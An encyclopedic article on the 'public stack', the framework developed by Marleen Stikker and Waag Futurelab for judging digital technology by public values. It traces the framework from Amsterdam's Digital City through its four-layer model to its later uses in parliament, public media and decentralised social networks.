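# Marleen Stikker's public stack: a framework for technology built on public values

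## From Amsterdam's Digital City to the first public stack, 1993 to 2019

The public stack is a framework for designing and judging digital technology by how well it serves society. The Dutch internet pioneer Marleen Stikker (born 1962) developed it with her colleagues at Waag Futurelab, a research institute for art, technology and society in Amsterdam. Stikker founded Waag in 1994 with Caroline Nevejan, a programme maker, and housed it in an old city gate on the Nieuwmarkt. Fairphone, which makes smartphones that their owners can open and repair, began at Waag as a campaign in 2010 and later became a separate company.

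Engineers use the word "stack" for the layers that together make a digital product work. An example from Waag's *How do we fix a broken internet?* is a WhatsApp message: the app sends it, a 4G network carries it and a smartphone runs the app. None of the three is any use without the others. Someone who distrusts WhatsApp can install another messenger, but the phone, its operating system and the mobile network stay the same. Looking at the layers one at a time shows where the trouble sits and which parts have a replacement. Waag compares the whole to spekkoek, an Indonesian-Dutch layer cake that one bad layer will spoil. (The American theorist Benjamin Bratton's book *The Stack*, from 2016, is a different thing: a theory of how planet-wide computing reshapes political sovereignty.)

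Waag uses "public stack" both for the open, fair and safe alternatives that already exist and for an ideal in which every layer of the stack is based on public values. Public values are aims a society shares, such as privacy, equality and democratic accountability.

### The Digital City

In the summer of 1993, going online meant typing Unix commands on a black screen. Stikker, who then worked at the Amsterdam debating centre De Balie, realised that this would put most people off. She found her technical partners at a hackers' camp in a polder near Lelystad. They were the makers of *Hack-Tic*, a hackers' magazine that also sold dial-up access from a living room in Amsterdam-Zuidoost, as Stikker recounts in *Het internet is stuk* ("The internet is broken", 2019). The Digital City was modelled on the North American Freenets, community networks that gave the public access to the internet. Stikker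 cited the municipal elections of March 1994 to argue for public money, and the city and two ministries paid for a ten-week trial. Netkwesties, a Dutch publication on internet affairs, puts the subsidy she raised at 600,000 guilders.

De Digitale Stad (the Digital City) opened on 15 January 1994. At first it consisted of text menus, through which a visitor could go to the post office, the library, the town hall or a private house. The central station led to the rest of the internet. Twenty telephone lines served the whole country, and the queues were long. DutchNews' *Dutch digital city from 1994 is part of Unesco’s memory list* (2023) gives 10,000 residents within six weeks. Waag's *Digital City DDS* gives 100,000 users for the first half year, a figure that may include casual visitors. A web version in 1995 added a map of themed squares with houses between them, cafés for chatting and a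 generated avatar for each resident. If a resident neglected their house for three months, somebody else could squat it.

The town hall was the most political part of the Digital City. Amsterdam handed over its entire administrative information system on disk, and users consulted it more than nine thousand times in the first ten weeks. The squatters of a building called Villa Omval searched it before a council debate and confronted councillors with inconsistencies in years of deliberation. Stikker tells the story as evidence of better-informed citizens, and it is, but the city still demolished Villa Omval, so the story also shows the limit of what information could do for them.

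The Digital City's users did not look much like Amsterdam's population. When Schalken and Tops surveyed them in April 1994, they found mostly young, highly educated people, and only nine percent were women, although the organisers had put five free terminals in public places. Homeless people used the one in the town hall.

Stikker chaired the organisation and was nicknamed "mayor". She managed it day to day with Felipe Rodriquez and Joost Flint, and they soon had to deal with a prosecution complaint about a Nazi anthem that someone had posted in a discussion group. The three agreed that users were responsible for what they posted, that existing law applied, and that the police needed a warrant. The operators were technically able to follow what a user did but decided not to.

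Residents of the Digital City had no vote. It was a foundation, a Dutch legal form without members, and some residents wanted more control. The organisers were busy keeping it solvent and treated the demand as a burden. Stikker now calls that a missed chance and thinks an association or cooperative with an elected mayor might have worked better.

The Digital City failed for financial reasons. After the first public investments, it had to earn its own income. It found no public funding for a non-profit digital space, and it could not take venture capital because it had no private owners. It supported itself by building and hosting websites for civil-society organisations, which left less time for its residents. Flint, who had succeeded Stikker in 1996, dissolved the foundation in 2001, which grieved the residents. A company selling email and web services kept using the name. Waag blames the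 end of municipal subsidy for the failure, but on Stikker's account that can only be part of the explanation, since the Digital City had been supporting itself for years.

Stikker concluded that artists, hackers and activists can design digital places around public values, and that such places need lasting public funding. Her account also supports the conclusion that residents could neither elect the mayor nor stop the closure.

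### What broke, and why it matters that someone broke it

By 1999 Waag and the media activist Eric Kluitenberg had published a list of questions and answers on "Public Domain 2.0", an online public space that neither commercial interests nor a state monopoly would dominate, and whose form citizens would help to decide. This idea anticipated, in outline, the later contrast between private, state and public stacks.

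*Het internet is stuk* describes the early internet as a commons, a resource that a community governs together under shared rules. Engineers who mostly knew one another ran it by consensus. In the late 1990s venture capital turned it into a marketplace. Then, as the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff has described, Google built a business between 2001 and 2004 on profiling people from their searches, and other companies copied it. Governments did not counter this, because they were spying too, as Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency showed in 2013. Stikker also blames people who click "accept" and officials who hand public tasks to companies.

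Stikker's case for repair depends on her claim that technology is never neutral. She holds that surveillance resulted from people's choices and is not inherent to the internet, so other people could choose differently. She made the same point in a 2018 SIDN interview, *Now's the time to step up the fight*, adding that much code is unreadable, so outsiders cannot see which choices its makers built in.

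The book's best illustration is DigiD, the login that Dutch people use for government services. Stikker and a colleague at Waag, Tom Demeyer, looked into who had designed it. They found that web shops, the tax authority and makers of card readers had all taken part, but nobody had represented citizens. Usability testing of the finished product did not make up for that. Stikker (2020), in *open de black box*, extends the point to databases, arguing that whoever decides which categories a form offers also decides how people can describe themselves.

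The evidence supports a modest version of Stikker's claim: design favours some uses over others, and how much it matters depends on who controls the layers around it. Some of her own material supports the objection that users determine what a tool becomes. TCP/IP, the set of rules computers use to exchange data on the internet, carried both the open network she misses and the commercial one she deplores. At a conference in Prague in 1994, people from China and the Middle East told her that they wanted the internet as an instrument of government and did not want to give citizens more power. But neither the protocol nor the users alone determined the outcome. Stikker describes Rob Blokzijl, a scientist in Amsterdam responsible for one of the world's thirteen main routers, who could have intercepted or blocked traffic but left it alone because he and his peers thought that was right. No rule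 or institution protected that kind of restraint once the internet became commercial.

This is a reason to look at the whole stack, and Stikker proposes remedies for different parts of it. She wants governments to require open source in their purchasing, stricter enforcement against large technology companies, technical education for everyone, and designers from more than one discipline. She also describes in some detail a scheme for shared bicycles. Rental firms would offer their bikes on a common platform and receive payment, but no data about the renter. The city could use the data to study traffic, and the police could ask for it through an official request. Cities would make these terms a condition of a permit. Stikker expects that many bike-sharing companies would then stay away, because she believes they come for the data.

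She admits the subtitle is somewhat boastful in promising that "we" can repair the internet, and says there is no simple solution.

### The summit of 2018 and its diagram

A year before the book came out, Waag tried to draw the public stack at the Public Stack Summit, a full-day conference on a boat at the start of Amsterdam's WeMakeThe.City festival. According to Waag's *Public Stack Summit*, many good alternatives were being developed, but nobody had yet put together an overview of how they might connect into a complete stack. Participants argued over definitions and drew up tables, and Stikker presented the first results at the festival.

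The slides, Waag's *public stack summit*, list thirteen layers. Eight of them would be at home in an engineer's drawing:

- hardware and infrastructure
- firmware, the software built into a device
- BIOS, the program that starts a computer
- operating system
- protocol, the rules by which machines exchange data
- standards and schemas, the agreed formats for that data
- application
- services

The other five are natural and human resources, business model, policy, governance and values. Including these departs from ordinary technical usage, because it puts mines, factories, investors and regulators on the same list as the operating system.

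The slides also list "some of the principles": decentralisation, free software (free as in freedom, not price), peer-to-peer encryption, no tracking, and an ethical business model. People may read, change and share free software. Peer-to-peer encryption presumably means that only the sender and recipient can read a message.

The Digital City is a good case to check against this list. Its code was open, its managers had ruled out tracking users, and it did not seek to maximise profit. But everything ran on the organisation's own servers, so it was not decentralised, and the ban on tracking was a promise that the technology did not enforce. The slides are more a prompt for discussion than a test. They give the principles no weights and set no threshold for passing, so they can't be used to determine whether the Digital City was a public stack.

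### Consumer, subject, citizen

The best-known part of the drawing sets three kinds of stack side by side.

| | Private stack | State stack | Public stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised through | Market | State | Commons |
| Technology | Closed | Closed | Open |
| People as | Consumers | Subjects | Citizens |

The diagram also includes the words "distributive" and "regenerative". Both are terms used by the British economist Kate Raworth, whose *Doughnut Economics* Stikker draws on heavily. A regenerative activity respects a system's capacity to recover, whereas an extractive one takes the profit and depletes the system. A distributive activity spreads value instead of concentrating it among a few owners. Raworth divides the economy into market, state, commons and household, but the household is missing from the diagram.

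The contrast works well as a teaching device but is less accurate as a description, starting with the state. A democratic government answers to voters and courts, and the people it governs are citizens in the full sense. Stikker recognizes this in *open de black box*, where she uses a different scheme from the one on the slide. She pairs government with the citizen and the market with the consumer, then adds the commons as something citizens can form among themselves. Government technology need not be closed, either. Stikker praises the British government's digital service for choosing open source, which she says saved £1.6 billion in three years, and the Dutch student finance agency for publishing its code. The label "subject" fits secret mass surveillance, which she probably had in mind, but it fits a municipal website poorly.

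The market column has similar exceptions. Fairphone is a company, and companies pay many of the programmers who maintain Linux, the open-source operating system that Stikker says runs more than half of all internet servers. Android phones also use Linux.

Stikker recognizes that the categories can overlap. She cites Linux as a case where a commons and a market combine well, where anyone may use the code and firms earn money from services around it. States can also make agreements with commons, and her example is local governments that manage edible forests with residents.

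The diagram can reasonably be read as showing three pure types, with real products somewhere in between. A government that opens its code and lets people contest its decisions would then have moved towards the public stack. But this reading changes the diagram's meaning, because a technology's type would no longer depend on who owns it, but on how the owner behaves at each layer.

The commons column needs the same scrutiny but gets less. The American economist Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for her research on commons, found that they last when membership is clear, the people affected by the rules help write them, and there are sanctions and a cheap way to settle disputes. The authorities must also recognise the arrangement, so a commons depends on the state from the start. The Digital City belonged to neither the market nor the state and called its users inhabitants, but it did not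 meet Ostrom's condition that they help write the rules.

### Authorship and date

The public stack seems to have been a group effort, though it is commonly called Stikker's and she has been its main public voice. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Marleen Stikker ‘I hope the data agreement invites action’* names Waag as the initiator. Waag organised the summit with DECODE, a European research project on giving people control over their personal data, and acknowledges funding from the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme. DECODE ran from February 2017 to December 2019. Waag lists fourteen partners in the project, including universities, the city governments of Amsterdam and Barcelona, and commercial firms such as Thoughtworks. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, DECODE's aim was an open, distributed system for managing online identity and data, with access rules modelled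 on Creative Commons licences. Public money and a consortium that included private companies therefore helped to produce the drawing that separates the commons from both state and market.

The name, the list of layers and the three-way contrast were all on the slides in 2018. Waag's *Research Agenda* (2026) says that Waag launched the public stack in 2020, but that can only be the date of the fuller, four-layer model.

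## The four-layer model of 2020

On the slides of 2018 the operating system, the business model and the raw materials all stood on one list. Waag's *Routekaart Digitale Toekomst* (2020), in English *Roadmap Digital Future*, gives them an order. Waag produced it for the Dutch parliament's committee on digitalisation and built it around a drawing of an iceberg. Most people know a technology only by the tip, such as an app or a doorbell with a camera. Most of what determines its behaviour lies under water. From the bottom up, the iceberg has four layers:

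- the foundation: decisions about aims, rights, oversight and money that come before any design
- the design process: who contributes ideas, who tests, and in whose interest
- the technology stack: cables, devices and software
- the citizen perspective: what people see and can do in everyday life

A choice in one layer affects every layer above it. If the founders of a service decide to fund it with advertising, the designers will look for ways to hold people's attention and the software will collect data about them. The person using the service, at the top of the stack, encounters these choices as a button marked "accept". Waag moved the business model, governance, values and raw materials down into the foundation, and made the design process, which was missing from the 2018 list, a separate layer.

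### The foundation

Waag divides the foundation into four parts. Each part has a condition that should hold and a page of questions for checking whether it does.

| Part | Condition | Some of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions and aims | All stakeholders take part, and the goal is clear | What problem should this solve? Who defines success? Whose interest seems decisive? |
| Rights and values | The initiative protects human rights and respects public values | How does it protect human rights? Does anyone represent future generations? |
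| Governance and oversight | Society as a whole keeps its grip on digitalisation | Who must account for the initiative, and to whom? How can citizens call it to account? |
| Social and economic considerations | The financial model respects people and planet | What is the funding model? Is the production chain fair? How does society share risk and profit? |

The list has 37 entries, and one, about the regulator's powers, appears under both governance and economics. Some questions have factual answers, such as how much the technology burdens the environment, while others require judgement, such as whether all parties, including people and the planet, end up better off. Answering the questions about who has a stake and how they take part would have shown that citizens were absent from the design of DigiD.

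The roadmap points to existing lists of values, such as one that professionals in Amsterdam drew up for the use of data. In November, van der Waal, Stikker and colleagues (2020) proposed three values of their own in *Digital European Public Spaces*. Their subject is the digital public space, an online place where people act as citizens under democratically accountable rules. They sort existing sites by the kind of physical place each resembles. Facebook is like a shop, DigiD is like a municipal building, and Wikipedia is like a community allotment. They leave the category for parks and city squares empty because they think no digital public space exists yet.

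Such a space should be open, democratic and sustainable. "Open" means accessible to everyone, with marginalised groups as the starting point for the design. For digital identity in Amsterdam, the design would start with undocumented people. "Democratic" means that processes are as transparent as possible, and that people can hold the gatekeepers of information to account and control their own personal data. "Sustainable" means that the space is environmentally sustainable and can last socially and democratically.

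The three words come from the European Commission's digital strategy, one of whose objectives is an "open, democratic, and sustainable society". Van der Waal and colleagues chose them after comparing manifestos and interviewing people, mostly from foundations, universities, the media and digital-rights groups. They admit that no single group can dictate public values, and that agreeing on them would take a long, open process beyond the scope of their research. The values in the foundation layer are therefore a proposal by experts that the public has yet to discuss.

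### The technology stack and open standards

The part of the model closest to an engineer's drawing has five technical layers:

- application: the program a person uses, such as a web browser
- operating system: the software that makes the parts of a device work together, such as Windows or Linux
- firmware and drivers: the link between those parts and the operating system, which for example turns a press of the "a" key into a digital message
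- equipment: laptops and phones, and increasingly fridges and washing machines
- infrastructure: internet cables, phone masts, GPS satellites and data centres

Each layer has its own builders and form of organisation, so the opportunities to intervene differ. Laptop owners can usually install another operating system, but this is impossible on most other devices, and manufacturers sometimes stop owners from changing the firmware.

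Four context layers run through all five. One is the service that the layers deliver together. To play a song, Spotify needs its app, the phone's operating system and firmware, the headphones, the network and a server in a data centre. Another is security, which regulates access. Waag points out that information in a safe at the bottom of the Pacific is secure, but nobody can get at it. A third is data and algorithms, and the fourth is protocols and standards.

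Email uses an open standard, so anyone who knows an address can write to it from any computer, whichever company provides the mailbox. People can switch providers and still write to everybody they know. WhatsApp and Telegram each use a closed protocol, so people can send messages only if they accept the company's service and own a device it supports. To leave, they must give up their contacts or persuade them to leave too. This dependence is known as lock-in. An open standard prevents it because no single supplier controls the way to reach people.

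That still leaves the provider free to treat its users badly. Gmail exchanges mail by the open standard, but Van der Waal and colleagues class it as a corporate-private space because Google sets the terms of the mailbox. Waag's own choices show how hard it is to satisfy every layer. *Working from home in the Public Stack*, its list of alternatives from the start of the pandemic, recommends Telegram. Soon afterwards, the roadmap used Telegram as an example of a closed protocol.

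### The design process

The roadmap has only a page on the design process. It recommends methods such as co-creation, in which everyone with a stake helps with the design, and leaves the choice open. Designers then asked Waag how to put the model into practice. Waag worked on this with INFO, a digital agency, and the Cities of Things Lab at TU Delft, a technical university. The project was small, with a budget of €45,648, most of it subsidy, according to *Public Stack*, a page by CLICKNL, the Dutch creative industry's research consortium.

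Waag describes a comparison between the design of an open-source service and the design of a service for a commercial client, followed by trials of suitable methods on projects that INFO had under way. Waag's *Technologie ontwerpen vanuit publieke waarden* (2022), the published outcome, draws on interviews about three types of service, a session with experts and earlier work. It contains no side-by-side comparison and no results from the trials. Its conditions are therefore advice, without evidence that following them leads to better technology:

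- Take a broad view of design. It begins with the reason for making the product and the way it will earn money, and it continues through maintenance. Lawyers and financial advisers shape the result too.
- State values and assumptions openly, and keep asking ethical questions.
- Let outsiders take part, and publish the choices made and the reasons for them.
- Check that the team has the skills for this, and bring in people from the social sciences and humanities.

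In the interviews, some designers said they had more room to discuss assumptions with small or new companies than with governments, an awkward finding for a programme for public values. A public tender usually comes with a formal list of requirements, which is hard to change by the time a designer wins the contract. Waag advises designers to start discussing assumptions while the client is still drafting the list, and advises clients to include values in it.

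Waag's best example came from a government. CoronaMelder, the Dutch app that warned people who had been near someone with Covid-19, began with a plan to hand the work to one company. After protests, including from a coalition that Waag had joined, the health ministry opened up the process. The developers shared code, designs and research online from the beginning. They interviewed more than 180 citizens in person, and over 750 citizens and experts commented on the designs. The testers included people with poor sight and people who read with difficulty. But the citizens had no say in the choice to run the app on a system built by Google and Apple, because that choice predated the design process.

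The other example is Matrix, an open standard for chat, with an app called Element. A non-profit foundation owns the standard. Two of its five members work for the company behind Element and three come from outside, so the company cannot outvote the rest. The company earns its money from consultancy and from sponsors who pay for new features that everyone can then use. The French government, for example, paid for voice messages. Waag still worries that users may come to depend on Matrix's expertise, and that Matrix may be just one more protocol.

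The four conditions left open how to design a public stack. CLICKNL's *Balanced Choices* describes a later project, with a grant of €244,798, to develop a design strategy. It says the project was started because Waag, which had often used the model to analyse technology, had never integrated it with established design methods.

### A video call, layer by layer

When lockdowns moved meetings online in 2020, van der Waal and colleagues used the model to examine video conferencing. At the foundation, they asked who a tool should suit, who decides whether it succeeds, whether it guarantees privacy and how its provider makes money.

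At the application layer, the choice is between a tool that runs in a web browser and a program that people must install. The browser is easier but restricts what the tool can do. An installed program can use everything the operating system offers, which may mean stronger encryption or more intrusion.

The infrastructure can be peer-to-peer, where the participants' devices connect directly, or client-server, where everything passes through a machine that somebody else usually runs. Direct connection keeps that third party out, but each device has to do more. In a call with N people, each device sends N − 1 streams of sound and video and receives the same number.

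If ten people connect directly, each person uploads nine streams. At 1.5 megabits per second per stream, that is 13.5 megabits per second, which is too much for many home connections. With a server that forwards the streams, each person uploads only one and still downloads nine, while the server takes in ten and sends out ninety. Somebody has to own that server and pay for it, so a decision about infrastructure leads back to the questions about money and control in the foundation.

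Waag ran into this when it experimented with Jitsi, an open-source tool for video calls. It also listed BigBlueButton and SylkServer as open-source options. Waag explains that users of all three depend on someone to host the software. Most people can't do that themselves, and the quality of larger calls suffers. Waag was "still searching" for good alternatives.

The context layers add further complications. Before people can talk, their devices have to find each other, which engineers call signalling. Without a server, each device must keep track of who is online, which is hard work for a phone. Many devices also sit behind a router that hides their internet address for security, so others cannot reach them directly. Even a peer-to-peer tool therefore often needs a server to connect them. A direct connection also reduces privacy, because it reveals a person's internet address to the other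 party. For this reason Signal, a messaging app known for privacy, sends calls with people outside the user's address book through its servers.

The type of encryption determines what the server's operator can learn. Transport encryption protects data on its way to and from the server, but the operator can read it while it is there. With end-to-end encryption, only the participants' devices hold the keys. Zoom once advertised end-to-end encryption even though its own server generated and distributed the keys, which meant that Zoom had them too.

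With real end-to-end encryption, a server can forward streams that its operator cannot read. The ten people still upload one stream each and need not trust the host with what they say, but they must still trust it with who talked to whom. The server can no longer record the meeting, let people dial in by phone or detect who is speaking to save bandwidth, and the encryption is a burden on weaker devices.

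In 2020 few tools offered end-to-end encryption. Most browser-based tools used WebRTC, an open standard for live sound and video that grew out of software Google had bought and released, and WebRTC did not yet support it. Jitsi, BigBlueButton and SylkServer all lacked it. As a compromise, Van der Waal and colleagues suggested using a server run by an organisation the users trust. They added that a well-meaning host can still be hacked, and that a small one may lack the means to secure its server.

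From the citizen perspective, some of this is hardly visible. People mostly choose a tool for ease of use and features, while privacy and security are harder to judge. Anyone who doesn't need accessibility can easily overlook it. Blind people found Jitsi difficult because it relied on visual cues that a screen reader could not convey.

### Identity

The main point of the same report's case study on identity management is that people can be trustworthy without giving their names. Someone can prove a single fact, such as being a doctor or living in Amsterdam, with a digital statement signed by a recognised authority. IRMA, a Dutch app, already worked this way. On an imagined health forum, labels would show who is a doctor, a patient or a relative, so readers could be wary of an unlabelled stranger who praises a medicine. But van der Waal and colleagues see a danger in extending this to reputation.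 If people could carry a score from one platform to another, a high score might become a condition for taking part in society.

### A model without a pass mark

The model can't be used to decide whether WhatsApp or Jitsi was better in 2020 because, like the 2018 slides, it has no weights or pass mark. Jitsi had open code, used an open standard and could run on anyone's server, but whoever ran the server could listen in. WhatsApp had a closed protocol and belonged to Facebook, but it had end-to-end encryption. Someone who cared most about confidentiality would choose WhatsApp, while someone who cared most about independence from a supplier would choose Jitsi.

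According to van der Waal and colleagues, an application is in line with the public stack once all its layers "reflect shared values and public participation". Nearly everything fails this test. A video tool with perfect code still runs on an iPhone or Windows laptop, and CoronaMelder's open design process did not extend to the system from Google and Apple. By 2022 Waag knew of few digital services, if any, that met the principles in full. The test therefore cannot separate good products from bad ones, and a maker who repairs one layer out of five gets no credit.

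Waag would reply that this was never the purpose. It holds that checklists cannot capture public values, and that every software update brings new choices to weigh. Fixed weights would also fit some products badly. In *European Digital Public Spaces*, an August version of the same report, van der Waal, Stikker and colleagues (2020) observed that the relevant layers and dilemmas depend on the tool. End-to-end encryption, for example, matters a great deal for a talk with a doctor but very little for a public lecture. In November they called the model a basis for "critical inquiry". Their video case supports that description, because it led them from picture quality to the question of who pays for the server, which a comparison of features would probably not have raised.

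The inquiry into the video case, however, leaves out energy use and raw materials, although sustainability is one of the three values and the roadmap has questions on both. A short list of questions that every analysis must answer would have exposed the gap without requiring scores.

The objection is stronger now that Waag calls the public stack "an assessment framework for existing technology" in its 2026 research agenda. An assessment can end in a reasoned judgement instead of a number, but a city choosing between two bids must rank them, and the 2020 model has no method for doing so. The city would have to add its own minimum requirements, such as an open standard or end-to-end encryption, and defend them to the losing bidder.

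## Use by parliament, public media and cities, 2020 to 2026

Waag wrote the roadmap for the Dutch House of Representatives, the Tweede Kamer, whose members felt they were losing their grip on digital technology. In July 2019 they set up a temporary committee of seven to work out how parliament could regain it. The committee published its findings in May 2020 in *Update vereist. Naar meer parlementaire grip op digitalisering* ("Update required"). In one of its examples, from October 2019, ministers sent parliament three letters about artificial intelligence on the same day, and three parliamentary committees dealt with them separately, each with its own spokespeople.

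Waag became involved through Stikker, one of four advisers on the committee's sounding board. In January 2020 the board offered to make a roadmap. The committee accepted, and Waag delivered it on 10 April. Parliament did not choose the public stack by comparing it with other frameworks, so its use of the roadmap is little evidence of how the public stack would fare against a rival.

The committee did use some of the content. It credited Waag with the iceberg image and repeated several of its questions: which suppliers a technology depends on, where the data are, how regulators can check it, whether everyone involved gains, and what the revenue model is. It also applied the image to parliament, whose members tended to react to the tip and leave the rest unmentioned. When they debated cameras that read number plates, for instance, the parties argued about how long to keep the records and hardly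 discussed whether the cameras were desirable at all.

The committee's five recommendations, however, are about organisation. It wanted a standing committee on digital affairs, a yearly research agenda, support for other committees, a watertight system of laws and supervision, and earlier attention to European legislation. None of the recommendations requires members to ask Waag's questions. The committee had gone to Radboud University for a method of assessing digital issues, and the university drew one up from a study of ten years of debates.

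The House set up the standing committee in 2021. Waag can claim little of the credit, because a comparison of foreign parliaments by the Rathenau Institute, which studies technology and society, had already supplied the model. Germany's parliament had created such a committee in 2013. (It had struggled, since its subject was spread over four ministries and committees with a single ministry had more status.)

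### PublicSpaces and the Digital Power Wash

PublicSpaces, a coalition of more than thirty Dutch broadcasters, museums, festivals, libraries and other non-profit bodies, has gone further than parliament and examined the tools its members use. The coalition began in 2018 and had a draft manifesto by April of that year, according to *Creating PublicSpaces* (Bogaerts, van Dijck and Zuckerman, 2023), although Waag's account places it after the work on the public stack. The 2018 date makes the coalition as old as Waag's first diagram and two years older than the four-layer model. Waag was a founding partner, so each project may have influenced the other.

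The founders first wanted to build their own social media platform but soon found that they couldn't, so they settled for finding and supplying alternative software. They left out cables, data centres and devices because they lacked the money and expertise. In Waag's terms, they work on a few layers of the stack and accept the rest as given.

VPRO, a public broadcaster, is a clear example of their dilemma. It promotes its documentary series *Backlight* on Facebook and YouTube, though the series is often critical of big technology companies. Dutch law binds VPRO to values such as privacy and diversity, so it could in principle lose funding as well as credibility over this conflict.

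The coalition's method for dealing with this is the Digital Power Wash, which VPRO tried first:

1. Staff from different departments list every digital tool the organisation uses, and separate internal tools from those the audience encounters.
2. They answer yes-or-no questions about each tool, grouped under openness, transparency, accountability, autonomy and user-centredness.
3. They calculate a score from 0 to 100, in which each of the five values counts for 20.
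4. They draw up a plan for changing settings and replacing tools, taking account of urgency and cost.
5. They publish the scores and the plan, which is a condition for earning a PublicSpaces badge.

Unlike Waag's model, the Power Wash has weights, and they illustrate the problem Waag feared. A tool could score zero on user-centredness, which includes privacy, and still score 80 overall. A broadcaster worried about tracking would have to look at the separate answers. The score also depends on how an organisation sets up the tool. Google Analytics, which measures visits to a website, scores higher if it hides part of each visitor's internet address.

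VPRO's first trial covered nine of its 25 tools. Tracking pixels, the invisible images that companies such as Meta and Google's parent Alphabet use to follow visitors and target advertising, scored below 20, and VPRO began to reconsider them. It also decided to replace Google Analytics with Matomo, which does the same job in a way that fits the coalition's values. Bogaerts and colleagues name no other replacement. They report the decision to switch but give no figures on its cost or on staff satisfaction.

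Bogaerts worked for both VPRO and PublicSpaces, so the article is partly an insider's account, though a frank one. The method relies on organisations scoring themselves honestly. Publication is meant to embarrass those that don't, but the article says this assumption has yet to be confirmed in practice. A more serious weakness is that the method can identify a gap without providing a way to fill it. VPRO could replace its visitor statistics tool without its audience noticing, but it could not do the same with YouTube, because the audience is there.

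### Amsterdam after 2025

There was also a plan for a digital public space in Amsterdam by 2025, but the space does not seem to have opened. In June 2026, van Leeuwen and Drosten, who work at Waag, and their colleagues were still urging the city, in *Amsterdam, be explicit about technology*, to make open social networks its standard channel so that it would no longer depend on commercial platforms. This suggests that the city had probably not yet done so.

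Amsterdam has been involved in smaller ways. Civic Interaction Design's *What if social media were not commercially driven but had public values* mentions discussions with the city, PublicSpaces and the makers of PubHubs, a non-commercial platform for moderated conversation and digital identity. The discussions still concerned basic questions, such as how to design, finance and run such a service.

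In July 2025 Waag brought news organisations together at the official residence of Amsterdam's mayor, Femke Halsema, where they pledged to move from "big tech" to "public tech". A year later, the newspapers NRC and de Volkskrant and the journalism sites De Correspondent and Follow the Money had started initiatives to that end, according to Waag Futurelab's *Open Socials*. The signatories did not publish the agreement, according to Netkwesties' *Overeenkomst NRC, Volkskrant, Nu.nl en Follow the Money met gemeente Amsterdam*. Not publishing it was a poor choice for journalists who had signed it at a mayor's residence in the name of openness.

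### Building social media

Waag has meanwhile tried to build part of a public stack itself, using decentralised social media. In these networks, many organisations run their own servers and exchange posts through an open standard, as email providers do. The best known is the fediverse, which includes Mastodon for short messages, PeerTube for video and Pixelfed for photographs. Waag runs a Mastodon server, waag.social, that anyone may join.

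At the start of 2025, Waag Futurelab joined four other organisations in a campaign called MakeSocialsSocialAgain and began *Public Nodes*, a research project that runs until March 2027. Waag acknowledges that use of the fediverse remains limited, and is researching what designers need to make it attractive. It plans to produce a transition strategy and a toolkit of tested governance and business models, and to run trials with users. Waag sought testers for pilots from March 2026, and a "living lab" with media companies started in June.

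TheNextSocials is a call for support aimed at politicians, designers, public organisations and individual "pioneers". Waag, PublicSpaces and Mentaal.nl launched it at the PublicSpaces conference of 2025. Waag Futurelab calls it a growing movement but gives no number of members. European.Social, a wider alliance that Waag helped to found, has over 150 organisations and almost 700 individuals, counted as supporters rather than users.

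The most concrete result so far is oso.social, which Waag built with Eurosky, a European non-profit, and opened on 23 October 2026 in what it called a "soft launch". The daily newspaper Trouw was an early participant, according to Netkwesties' *Sociaal net van De Waag en wetsvoorstel Barbara Kathmann tegen big tech*. The service stores accounts on a server in Europe and uses the AT Protocol, an open standard from the American company Bluesky. Waag Futurelab's *Waag is building open socials with oso.social* explains that people can move to another server and take their posts, followers and identity with them. They can also reach people on Bluesky and other services that use the same protocol, so newcomers already have people to talk to. Waag also plans connections to the fediverse.

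In the four-layer model, this addresses lock-in at the protocol level and the business model in the foundation, but does not change the layers beneath the app.

Governance is less settled. Waag promises a platform where society makes its own rules, but it drew up the rules for waag.social itself. *Towards digital autonomy* (van der Waal, 2026) describes a proposal by Waag researcher Danny Lämmerhirt. Today a platform sets general terms, and individuals can block or mute what they dislike. Lämmerhirt wants a level in between, where groups of users decide together what is acceptable in their own community. This would give users some of the power that residents of the Digital City never had, but it would not by itself let them decide who runs the server or whether it stays open.

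### The idea abroad, and EuroStack

Stikker took the public stack to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, which planned to publish her paper in February 2025. In the abstract of *Digital public spaces are essential to democracy but have eroded*, Stikker (2025) argues that the belief that there is no alternative to big tech is self-fulfilling, because people who hold it stop trying to build one. She wants digital public spaces to be among Europe's highest priorities.

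She also admits that people disagree about what "digital public space" means. In the narrow sense, it is a platform for public debate that the public or a community owns and governs. In the wide sense, it is any contribution to open digital infrastructure, even a single software component. Whether Europe has any depends on the definition. Thousands of projects, including Matomo, meet the wide one, but it is doubtful that even waag.social meets the narrow one, since Waag owns it and sets the rules.

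International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, has borrowed more directly. Its starting point is digital public infrastructure, the shared systems on which governments and companies build services. Most governments concentrate on three of these: proof of identity, payments and secure exchange of data. Rodriguez (2026), in *The Case for a Democracy Stack*, proposes three more:

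- a digital information ecosystem, with support for independent journalism and public media
- tools for democratic participation, from consultations to voting
- a system through which people give and manage consent to the use of their data

Rodriguez takes the four layers from Waag and reproduces its drawing, presenting it as one of the most comprehensive of its kind. Her main change is to replace Waag's three values with four categories for judging democracies: rights, rule of law, representation and participation. These give the foundation a clearer but narrower standard, since environmental sustainability is not among them.

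Rodriguez's version also includes the state. Waag's 2018 diagram set the public stack against a state stack, but governments build much digital public infrastructure. Rodriguez warns that a later government could use this infrastructure for surveillance or repression, and she lists weak institutions and weak rule of law among the conditions that undermine safeguards. Her discussion paper recommends no particular architecture. It shows that people elsewhere find Waag's diagram useful for explaining the subject, which is roughly how the Dutch parliament used it too.

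EuroStack has a similar name to the public stack, but it is mainly about where control over technology lies geographically, while the public stack is about who exercises that control and for whom. Francesca Bria, Paul Timmers and Fausto Gernone set out the EuroStack plan in 2025. They want Europe to have its own supply at every level, from chips and networks to cloud services, software and AI, because it depends heavily on American and Asian companies. The plan also has room for open source and digital commons, and Bria had earlier led DECODE, Waag's partner in the 2018 summit.

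A service that reduces dependence on the United States does not necessarily meet Waag's standards. The social network W is a for-profit Stockholm company with private investors, and it expects to introduce advertising under European rules. It uses the same open protocol as oso.social, and either network could satisfy a government that only wanted to depend less on the United States. Under Waag's standards, W would still have to explain what its investors expect in return and what say its users have. Conversely, an American foundation hosts Wikipedia, which Waag calls a "community allotment".

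Waag Futurelab accepts that Europe needs more control over its technology. European ownership can help, since European courts and voters have more hold over a company in Stockholm than over one in California, but it does not give users a seat on the board. In its research agenda, Waag argues for ownership by communities as an alternative to government and business.

### Cost, convenience and audience

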